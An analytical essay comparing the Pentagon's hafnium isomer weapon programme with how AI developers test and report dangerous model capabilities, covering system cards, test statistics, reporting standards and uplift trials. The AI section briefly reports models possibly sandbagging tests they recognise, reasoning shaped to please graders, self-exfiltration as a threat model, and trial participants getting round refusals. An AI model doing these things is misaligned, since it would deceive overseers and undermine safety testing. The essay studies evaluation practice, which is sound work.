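DARPA asked the panel's 12 members to find the best way to make the isomer in quantity, a task that only made sense if the isomer could be triggered. When the panel met in May 2003, Collins told its members that the Argonne work was "without merit". William Herrmannsfeldt, the panel member who later calculated that a hafnium weapon could not work, says he had begged the co-chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from Argonne as well. He says Khan refused because it would be too disruptive.

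Herrmannsfeldt was an accelerator specialist who knew very little about hafnium when he joined. One of the first things he did was search for the word on Google, which led him to the Argonne experiment and then to the two reviews. So even a busy official could have found the contrary evidence easily.

In August 2003 he and four other panel members wrote to Stickley and Khan in a letter also signed by ten outside experts. They asked for a quick independent review of the evidence for triggering before the panel went on to study applications. No review followed. Instead, in January 2004, Stickley sent the critics a paper by Collins, whose group had produced the disputed results. It contained new data from SPring-8, and Stickley urged them to study it.

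Collins thought he had already faced enough scrutiny. In *Battle Over a Bomb*, a 2003 article for a Silicon Valley newspaper, he told Hasan that a European journal had appointed an editor to re-examine his work after a complaint and had found no reason to retract it. He also said he had invited his critics to a public talk in Hamburg and they had not come. These are fair points against the suggestion that he was hiding. But a journal can decline to retract a paper without endorsing its conclusion, and a government planning to spend millions on that conclusion needs to know more than that. The Hamburg meeting didn't settle the dispute either, since James Carroll, Collins's former student and co-author, chaired the session on isomers there and remained unconvinced.

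Some officials also relied on evidence that critics could not see. McDaniel told Weinberger that he and his colleagues had run three experiments at an X-ray source at Louisiana State University with DARPA's support. One seemed to corroborate Collins "very well", another was difficult to measure, and he had not yet analysed the third. He had published none of them because the data were noisy. Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia and the panel's other co-chairman, was nevertheless beginning to believe that triggering was real, partly because he trusted McDaniel's work. Robinson thus seems to have given more weight to an unpublished result from a co-author of the disputed paper than to two published null results from a team at three national laboratories.

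Panel members who disagreed had some reason to keep quiet. Herrmannsfeldt told Hasan that he could speak out because he was 72 and had no career left to protect, but that some of the others who signed the letter were a little nervous about theirs.

### The argument from technological surprise

DARPA acknowledged the scientific criticism. According to Weinberger (2008), in *Scary Things That Don’t Exist*, it defended the programme by appealing to "technological surprise", the fear that an adversary might unexpectedly get hold of a new weapon first. Pieced together from what officials said and wrote, the argument runs roughly as follows:

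1. A hafnium weapon would be devastating in an enemy's hands.
2. Other countries, Russia above all, are interested in making one.
3. Nobody can be certain that it is impossible, and experts have been wrong before.
4. A discovery in nuclear physics can become a weapon within a few years, so a country that waits for scientists to agree may wait too long.
5. The research costs little by military standards.
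6. Therefore the Pentagon should start working towards a weapon now.

Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, argued from the danger of an enemy weapon. In a written statement to Weinberger, he warned of isomer car bombs and suicide bombers. The harm would be serious if such a weapon were possible, but its likelihood also matters, and JASON had concluded that hafnium would make a poor weapon even if triggering worked.

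The evidence of foreign interest was thin. Zimmerman recalls an intelligence briefing in which officials described an expensive site in Russia whose purpose they did not know. The Russians were interested in isomers and seemed to be spending money in secret, so the officials concluded that the site was probably for isomer research. Even solid evidence of Russian interest would have been weak evidence that triggering was real. Russian and Ukrainian scientists had attended the 1995 workshop that settled on hafnium as the best candidate, and a Russian physicist co-wrote the 1999 paper, so some of the foreign interest was in the same unconfirmed claim. Herrmannsfeldt worried that the Pentagon's enthusiasm would encourage more foreign interest, especially after the Pentagon wrote in its public list of critical technologies that hafnium weapons had "the potential to revolutionize all aspects of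 warfare".

Nobody could rule hafnium out with certainty, but the same is true of many ideas. Zimmerman compares the briefing to a British intelligence paper from after the Second World War, which defended research on carrier pigeons by warning that "if we do not experiment, other powers will." Weinberger makes the more general point that possible things are not all equally likely. An official with a limited budget has to judge how likely each surprise is, and the experts' past mistakes do not help much with that, because they could be cited in support of any far-fetched proposal.

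The cost was small. DARPA's isomer contracts came to about $7 million. Ivan Oelrich, a former analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, told Weinberger that the Pentagon was spending about $16,000 a second, so the contracts equalled a little over seven minutes of its budget. Oelrich still thought the programme failed to meet any sensible standard. In a later article, *Superbomb*, Weinberger (2006) objected that bad projects take money from good ones. The cost would also have risen steeply if the programme had gone beyond research. Early estimates put the isomer at more than $1 billion a gram. McDaniel said the figure had since fallen to about $1 million, but some panel members expected the production facilities alone to cost $30 billion to $50 billion. An adversary would have faced similar costs, which makes a surprise less likely.

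The conclusion does not follow even if all five premises are true. If the worry is that an enemy might exploit a real effect first, the most urgent task is to find out whether the effect is real. Argonne had already tested that. Anyone who doubted Argonne's result had good reason to fund another independent test, but much less reason to look into mass production.

### The comparison with fission and the case of Fermi

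The claim about speed rested on one example, nuclear fission. The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List for 2002, which Weinberger quotes, put the time between the first scientific paper describing fission, in January 1939, and the first use of nuclear weapons, in August 1945, at "less than 6 years". It was about six years and seven months, which is still fast. Zimmerman says the State Department made much the same argument and put isomer weapons on an export control list, even while conceding that they were impossible for the time being.

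That pace was possible because fission was real and physicists knew it almost at once. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence in early January 1939. Before the end of the month, Otto Frisch in Copenhagen and a group at Columbia University in New York had each used electrical instruments to detect the energy released by splitting uranium nuclei. Hahn and Strassmann had relied on chemistry, so an error in the chemistry could not have produced all three results. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, had also explained the effect using an accepted model of the nucleus.

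By the end of 2002, almost four years after the Texas paper, other groups' published tests of the hafnium claim had found no effect. Within four years of Hahn and Strassmann's paper on fission, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had run a self-sustaining chain reaction. If fission is the model for how fast a new effect can turn into a weapon, hafnium was already far behind when DARPA set up its panel.

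Some real effects take years to reproduce because the equipment is rare or the signal is faint, so a lack of quick confirmation doesn't by itself show that a claim is false. Very few laboratories could obtain the hafnium isomer, which can explain a lack of attempts. But the scarcity doesn't explain why the Argonne team's sensitive experiment found nothing, since that team had the isomer and a far stronger X-ray source than the Texas group's.

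Officials can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a claim that turns out to be true, and Zimmerman worried about doing so. In 1939 Fermi approached the US Navy about research on fission explosives and had a brief, largely fruitless meeting with Admiral Stanford Hooper, whom Zimmerman remembers as the man who dismissed him. Zimmerman told Weinberger that he did not want to be "like the admiral who turned down Enrico Fermi". He first thought the hafnium claim sounded like bad science fiction, but he knew that fission had sounded like science fiction too.

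When Fermi went to the Navy in March 1939, several laboratories had already confirmed fission, and the open question was whether anyone could use it. With hafnium, the effect itself was in doubt. A cautious official in Hooper's place could have paid for a small study of chain reactions, and one in 1999 could have paid for a better triggering experiment. Zimmerman did something close to this when he commissioned JASON. He took the memory of Fermi as a reason to check his own instinct, not as a reason to believe Collins.

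### Who paid for the independent test

Weinberger followed the programme for years and is one of its sharpest critics, but she thinks it was "certainly not ridiculous" to explore military uses of hafnium at first, even over some scientists' objections, and that the Pentagon may sometimes be unable to wait for a consensus. She faults DARPA for then failing to pay an independent group to try to reproduce the 1999 result. The only experimenters it funded had taken part in the original work. She also faults it for concentrating on that one experiment and neglecting other isomers and methods. If hafnium had failed, DARPA would have learned little about whether another isomer might produce a surprise.

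The Energy Department, which did not run the weapons programme, paid for the independent Argonne test. According to Hazi, it funded the collaboration between Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos because the hafnium claims, if true, would raise new national security issues. The government was sensible to commission an independent check, but the agency that ran the weapons programme had no stake in it.

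The division of responsibility between the Energy and Defense Departments was again an obstacle after the panel members' letter. Many nuclear physicists hoped that the Energy Department would convene experts to judge the evidence, as it had done for cold fusion, the 1989 claim that a simple tabletop apparatus could produce nuclear fusion. A spokesman for its Office of Science told Physics Today that hafnium triggering was a matter for the Defense Department and that the Energy Department did not intend to get involved. Khan, who was helping to run the programme at DARPA, was on loan from the Office of Science.

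Along with supporters of the hafnium claim, DARPA funded Carroll, who was reporting null results. He told Weinberger that isomer research was still at a very basic stage while DARPA wanted to move fast, which he called "a mismatch between expectations and reality". DARPA also sponsored an internal review of the experiments, which expressed serious doubts about them. DARPA lacked any point at which such evidence would stop the work on production, and this was a bigger problem than any shortage of contrary evidence.

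McDaniel suspected that the critics' real objection was political, and argued that they were attacking the science to prevent a new weapon. Zimmerman and Herrmannsfeldt did worry about arms control, and said so. But their motives did not affect what the detectors at Argonne recorded, and an independent review would have been a good way to separate the physics from the politics.

### DARPA's retreat and the refusal of funds

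The programme began to shrink in early 2004. DARPA had planned to spend $10 million that year and $20 million in 2005. In late February, according to Herrmannsfeldt, two leading weapons scientists who opposed the programme called Tether together. DARPA then put off spending on production and said it would first try to prove triggering "to the satisfaction of the majority of the nuclear physics community". This was close to the request in the letter six months earlier, although DARPA still intended to run the experiments itself.

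Physics Today reported that DARPA had cut the $30 million roughly in half, while Weinberger gave the new total as $7 million. The lower figure fits better with the administration's request to Congress for $4 million in 2005. If the total had been $15 million, DARPA would have had $11 million to spend in 2004, more than it had planned before the cut.

Congress refused to authorize even the $4 million. The American Institute of Physics' *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reprints the two committees' reasons. The House committee cited the policy problems that an isomer weapon would raise and "the inability of distinguished scientists to replicate" the 1998 experiment, which Collins had published the following year. It was especially sceptical of research into production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. It had grounds for this, because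 the budget request listed an affordable production process among the programme's aims, alongside finding out whether X-rays could usefully trigger the isomer. The committee directed the Secretary of Defense to terminate the programme and said any further work belonged with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories.

The Senate committee also recommended removing the full $4 million, but in milder terms. It accepted that the potential payoff was large and sided with what it called the majority of expert opinion, which favoured a smaller programme of fundamental research. The Institute for Defense Analyses had given much the same advice in 2002.

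Zimmerman gives much of the credit to Weinberger's article, which appeared in March 2004 with an image of a proposed weapon that he found laughable. Publicity may well have helped, though DARPA had started to retreat before the article came out. As Zimmerman remembers it, the eventual law forbade the Defense Department to spend money on isomers. According to *Superbomb*, Congress cancelled only DARPA's weapon programme, and the Army and Air Force went on funding some isomer research unrelated to a bomb.

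### What secrecy did to the evidence

Most of the dispute took place in public. Collins told Weinberger that he had never held a security clearance and did not want one, and both sides published their measurements. Pressure for secrecy came later, in November 2003, when the State Department's Bureau of Nonproliferation asked why officials and scientists were discussing a possible new weapon so openly, and worried that terrorists or hostile states might benefit. Don Gemmell, a member of the Argonne team, replied that classifying the work would "protect this waste from public scrutiny".

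Both concerns were reasonable on their own terms. If triggering had worked, there would have been a case for keeping the details secret. But nobody had established that it worked, and secrecy would have made it harder to find out. Gibbons (2007), a former presidential science adviser, writes in his review of Weinberger's book *Imaginary Weapons* that classification can protect bad ideas from objective evaluation just as it can protect vital information from misuse.

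Supporters say a later experiment, TRIP, confirmed triggering. After Congress stepped in, the Energy Department supported some further work on hafnium, and Zimmerman says TRIP went ahead although all the reviewers had recommended against it. In 2006, Khan wrote to former members of the production panel, praising the result and warning them not to talk to Weinberger. Supporters could therefore cite a success to people inside the government while physicists outside had no data to examine.

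Secrecy also makes the absence of a published confirmation harder to interpret. Robinson had told Weinberger that if scientists firmly established triggering, the research would probably become classified "and you wouldn't read about it". On that view, people who believe the claim need not count the lack of a published confirmation against it. But an embarrassing failure would also go unpublished, so the published null results remain the better guide.

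DARPA seems to have eventually asked for public evidence. In June 2006 *Superbomb* reported that, as far as Weinberger had heard, the agency's director had told hafnium's supporters to publish their results in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money.

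## What AI developers report from their own tests

AI developers routinely publish the results of their own tests in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that usually comes out with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, largely because it was so good at hacking. A system card of any length is still mainly a single-lab report, because the developer chooses, runs and grades most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

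### From test tasks to a verdict

A developer begins by choosing tasks that resemble the harm it is worried about. It cannot let a model attack a real company, so it may use puzzles from hacking competitions, old flaws in real software or a simulated office network. It then has to judge whether a model that succeeds at these tasks would also succeed in a real attack. The tasks also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview solved every competition puzzle Anthropic gave it, so those puzzles could no longer distinguish it from a better model.

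The developer also decides how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. For its automated chemistry and biology tests, Anthropic ran several versions of Mythos Preview, including one without safeguards against harmful requests. It gave them software tools, revised their instructions after studying failures, and reported the highest score from any version. For its main cyber tests, it kept the default settings and turned off the model's extended reasoning, although the model could use a separate tool to think between steps. The chemistry and biology tests therefore tried to find the limit of the model's abilities, while the cyber scores may well understate them.

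Developers also choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing a task each time it tries. Averaged over many attempts, it scores 10%. If the developer allows ten attempts and counts any success as completing the task, the expected score rises to 65%. The higher figure applies better when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when a failed attempt sets off an alarm. Published cyber scores include both kinds. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, collects some scores from single attempts and others from as many as 16.

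Grading is easiest when a computer can check the outcome, such as whether the model has copied a secret file, but even then mistakes happen. Anthropic discovered that it had been marking some correct puzzle solutions as wrong, and warned that its new figures might not match those it had already published. An expert or another AI model has to grade long answers about laboratory work, and experts can disagree about whether a plan would work.

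Readers also need something to compare a score with. When Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added scores that human experts had achieved in other studies. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, which is much more informative than knowing that it beat its predecessors. The comparison wasn't perfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had.

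Finally, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. Developers usually write thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which test results would meet them. One Anthropic threshold covers models that can "significantly help" skilled groups create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that, read very literally, this already describes Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make such groups more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as requiring a much bigger change, like having a world-leading expert continuously on hand, and concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. It also said it would probably revise the wording. Its interpretation is reasonable, but it was published together with the results, so outsiders couldn't be sure beforehand which results would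 have met the threshold.

Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether its model had crossed a lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards regardless. This makes the decision about safeguards depend less on the capability assessment, but a developer can do this only if it already has safeguards it trusts.

### What sampling error covers

Part of the uncertainty in a test score is easy to calculate. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 independent tasks, or 30%. Another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks:

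√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.072

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. Here that is about 14 percentage points, so the range runs from roughly 16% to 44%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 18% to 45%. If the developer had set its threshold at 40%, it could not have determined from this test whether the model was above or below it. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many tasks.

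The calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample and that every score is correct. It therefore leaves out several problems:

- The model may have seen the solutions in its training data. When Anthropic's staff asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, acknowledge.
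- The grader may pass wrong answers or fail right ones.
- Weak elicitation may hide what the model can do.
- The model may perform below its ability because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the risk that Mythos Preview might act harmfully on its own, concedes that the company could not rule this out in its tests of whether the model could keep secrets.
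- The results may not be independent. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks produce 400 results, and putting 400 into the formula shrinks the margin to 4.5 points, but the developer has still sampled only 40 tasks.
- The developer may have reported the best of several scores. If five equally good versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 30%, took separate sets of 40 tasks, the best would score about 38% on average.

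Adding more tasks does not fix most of these problems. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, has a sampling margin of only about two points either way. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a CyberGym score of 67% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI now lists the same model at 74%, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. The revision is about three times the sampling margin.

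### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

The system card gives results from three main cyber tests.

| Test | Task | Size | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking competitions | 35 of the benchmark's 40 puzzles, ten attempts each | Solved every puzzle on every attempt |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 1,507 flaws, one attempt each | 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
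| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in a web browser into working exploits | 50 groups of crashes, five attempts each | 181 working exploits |

On Cybench, a perfect score mostly shows that the test was too easy. A model that could solve only 92% of such puzzles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of solving all 35. The 16-point gain on CyberGym is much too large to be due to chance, though Anthropic's later revision of the older score would roughly halve it. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the software flaws in the test are described too vaguely to work from, and suspects that the best models are close to the highest achievable score.

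The Firefox test produced the most striking result. It measured how often a model could write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something it should not, in this case copy a secret file. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, and the sampling formula gives a range of about 67% to 78%. But the attempts were far from independent. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. When the company removed those bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

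The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview can recognise a promising bug and build a working exploit from it, which Opus 4.6 could almost never do. It provides little evidence of what share of browser bugs the model could exploit, because four is a very small sample. Anthropic also left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines any program that takes over a web page, and other defences, so the model did not break into a complete browser. Carlini and colleagues give the figure of 181 in their main text and mention the missing sandbox in a footnote.

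Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release. The company did not base the restriction on a formal threshold, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds, did not require it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also describes a step up over previous models.

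In the same card, Anthropic also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It reached this conclusion even though its models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the change. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with staff, who attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic describes this as the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the research is confidential, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

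Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of research, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Some employees claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Colleagues followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic notes that it mainly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

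A developer has to rely on trends, surveys and impressions to show that a model can't yet speed up research dramatically. Anthropic accepts that its conclusions involve "judgment calls", and it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic says it withheld evidence because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed when it was announced, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe some of their strongest results, including an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox, without naming the software. They admit that this makes some claims "difficult to verify".

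As a partial remedy, Anthropic published a hash of each withheld document, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the contents from the code, but once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had that file in April 2026, but not that the file contained a working exploit. Anthropic points out that it could even have been empty. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

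The redactions in the risk report have no such limit. Anthropic removed passages that might help people misuse the model, and others that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. In the chapters on how it trained the model, it cites intellectual property as the reason for several redactions. One of these is in the discussion of whether the training had been influenced by the alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies. An outsider would particularly want to check this. Technical staff at Anthropic could read the full text, and the company said it would show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

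Much of what remains is candid. Anthropic disclosed that in about 8% of training episodes of one type, a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the scoring software. The model might therefore have learned to make its reasoning look good, and Anthropic didn't know how large the effect was. It also acknowledged that none of its capability tests directly covered the harmful actions it was assessing, such as secretly copying the model out of the company. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

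Within the year, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from this source to low, up from very low. It explained in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber tests had made it less certain.

### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

Developers were still interpreting loosely worded thresholds in autumn 2026. OpenAI says a model can reach its policy's Critical threshold for hacking in either of two ways: by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a hardened one must be.

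Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It based this on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. By 3 September, when OpenAI released the model, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold. The second claim requires positive evidence, whereas a developer may be unable to rule out a capability simply because its tests are too easy or too few. The overview describes a model that can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a little less demanding than the policy's "without human intervention".

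The system card also shows that published results can change. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in a list of revisions that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. This is good practice, but anyone who quotes a score from the card now needs to say which test version it came from.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Other fields have dealt with patchy reporting by agreeing on what a report must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose such a standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has six parts:

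1. The threat that the test relates to, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question.
2. The number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers.
3. The exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the elicitation.
4. Average or best scores, the uncertainty in them, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
5. How people performed on the same test, or a reason for having no human comparison.
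6. The developer's conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how much time staff had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed.

If publishing a detail would be hazardous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM measures only how fully a developer reports a test, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it completely. Readers could then tell from the description that the test is poor.

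Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, which leaves 23 to score. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 for at least one test, and another 8 were met only in part, while no report met the remaining 7. That is a generous way of counting, because it credits the whole group with the best example of each practice. Individual tests did worse:

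| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | Questions on laboratory protocols |
| OpenAI o3 | 8 of 22 | Long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Its best-reported test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Its best-reported test |

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have disproved the conclusion. The Texas group's hafnium claims also lacked such a statement.

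OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when asked to pick a single correct answer, which suggested no progress. When the test's creators later used a harder format that required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

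Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three developers had published before the STREAM standard existed. The researchers had helped write STREAM and had to use some judgement in applying it. But for most tests, two of them scored each item separately, and they let the companies challenge the results. These figures describe practice in spring 2025, not late 2026.

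STREAM's first version doesn't cover hacking, but its questions are still useful for Mythos Preview. For its three main cyber tests, Anthropic gives the number of tasks and attempts, the model's settings and the scores of earlier models. It doesn't give human scores or say in advance what result would have shown that the model lacked the capability.

### The proposal to require reproducibility

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that already asks authors about reproducibility, should enforce disclosure. They argue that AI safety suffers from an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A researcher who reports a new image classifier typically supplies the code and the test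 images, while a company that reports that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may offer only a few sentences and no protocol.

Under their proposal, a paper would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it and the conditions in which the model was tested, and would place each claim in one of three tiers. The first tier is for claims published with everything needed to repeat the test. The second is for claims whose evidence would be dangerous to publish and would instead be shown to a confidential panel or approved auditors. The third is for claims whose evidence cannot be shared even in confidence. A paper could mention these claims as background, but not use them to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. The rules would also cover claims that a model has crossed a threshold.

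Full disclosure can itself be hazardous. An attacker might learn something from a complete set of biological weapons questions with graded answers, or from a collection of exploits for unpatched software. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but argue that evidence withheld from the public can still be shown to some reviewers. Medical ethics boards already review private patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. If even a trusted panel can't see the evidence, they argue, the authors should make a weaker claim.

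This proposal addresses the hazard well and would have helped with hafnium. Supporters could still have mentioned the unpublished TRIP experiment, but they could not have used it as grounds for more research. The proposal is less useful for confirming results, because reading a developer's questions and scores is closer to re-analysis than replication, and the panel would probably miss a fault in how the developer ran the test. The panel would also review few papers, at most five in each conference cycle during its trial.

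Another difficulty is that developers don't need a conference to announce a dangerous capability. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example of the problem, but Anthropic published that model's system card and risk report itself. They reply that companies still submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it authority. That may be true of research papers, but the proposal would not cover system cards, where developers usually announce dangerous capabilities.

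### Developers' incentives

An alarming result can help a developer sell a model, attract attention and influence policy. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating for such reasons, and Epoch AI tested the charge by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and a rival model because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

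Anthropic had also claimed a large improvement in finding flaws, but Epoch AI thought the evidence for this was unclear. Partners using the model found many more flaws than before, but they had received up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Anthropic may therefore have exaggerated this half of its claim, though not the other.

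A developer can benefit just as much from a reassuring result, because finding no dangerous capability spares it the expense of safeguards, a delayed release and lost sales. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. An AI developer could mislead more subtly by testing only a model trained to refuse, or by stopping its elicitation early. Honest staff can do the same by mistake when they have only a few days before a launch.

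Commercial timing can also affect reporting. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critic's post, argues that Anthropic's partners had access to the model well before the company published the risk discussion its own policy required. As one of its two pieces of evidence, the post cites Anthropic's statement that it had already released the model to a small group of customers.

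An alarming claim is more believable when the developer gives something up by making it. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that it believed its own claim, although it still gained partners and publicity. But developers do not always give up much. Five months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold and released the model widely the same day, with stronger protections.

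Developers have incentives both to overstate and to understate capability, often within a single system card, so their motives are a poor guide to which way their results are wrong. A better guide is whether each choice in a test made the developer's conclusion easier or harder to reach. Anthropic reports the highest biology score from several versions of a model, which makes the model look more capable. This strengthens a finding that the model falls short of a threshold, because even its best score fell short. It would weaken a finding that a model had crossed one, much as the Texas group weakened its case by reporting a rise in selected gamma-ray lines. By this standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for investigating its own most impressive figure, the Firefox result, and reporting that nearly all the successes came from two bugs.

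## Controlled trials with people

Most results in a system card come from a model working alone. A person who wanted to do harm with its help would have to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones. Researchers run randomised uplift trials to find out how much a model helps such a person. Everyone in the trial attempts the same task, but only some of them get the model.

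### How an uplift trial works

The researchers assign people to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled or determined ones might choose the AI, and their ability would look like the model's help. With random assignment, the groups should differ only by chance and by access to the model, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

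Participants should resemble the people the researchers are worried about. Biology trials often recruit novices, because a model that made novices capable would greatly increase the number of people who could do harm. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, covers several skill levels. The researchers set hacking challenges for 157 people and gave AI tools to half of them.

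The comparison group can usually use the internet, which Anthropic calls "the most easily accessible alternative". But search engines now offer AI-written answers, so researchers have to block these to keep the comparison group from using AI. Fewer and fewer people use the internet without such answers.

Researchers can then grade a written plan, which is quicker and safer, or check whether people complete practical work.

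### Trials of written plans

Two trials from early 2024 tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. RAND had people work in small groups, while OpenAI had them work alone, as Walsh (2024) describes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not improve access to dangerous information.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports small gains from access to GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave a randomly chosen half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Specialists marked the answers to five research tasks without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the experts had a version that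 answered dangerous questions, while the students spent some of their time trying to get round refusals.

OpenAI described these gains as not statistically significant, but critics disputed how it reached that conclusion. The company had made 50 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of these would pass the usual 5% test by luck. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. None of the differences met the resulting 0.1% threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

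The correction is much better suited to finding out which of the 50 differences are real than to finding out whether GPT-4 helped at all. Total accuracy is a better measure of whether it helped, but researchers can't pick the most favourable measure after seeing the results. Naming total accuracy as the main outcome in advance would have avoided most of the argument.

The correction also made a small trial much less sensitive. With 25 people in each group, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. After a correction for 50 comparisons, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI pointed out that such methods mainly prevent false alarms, while a missed danger could do much more harm here. It also didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous, and a significance test could not have determined that.

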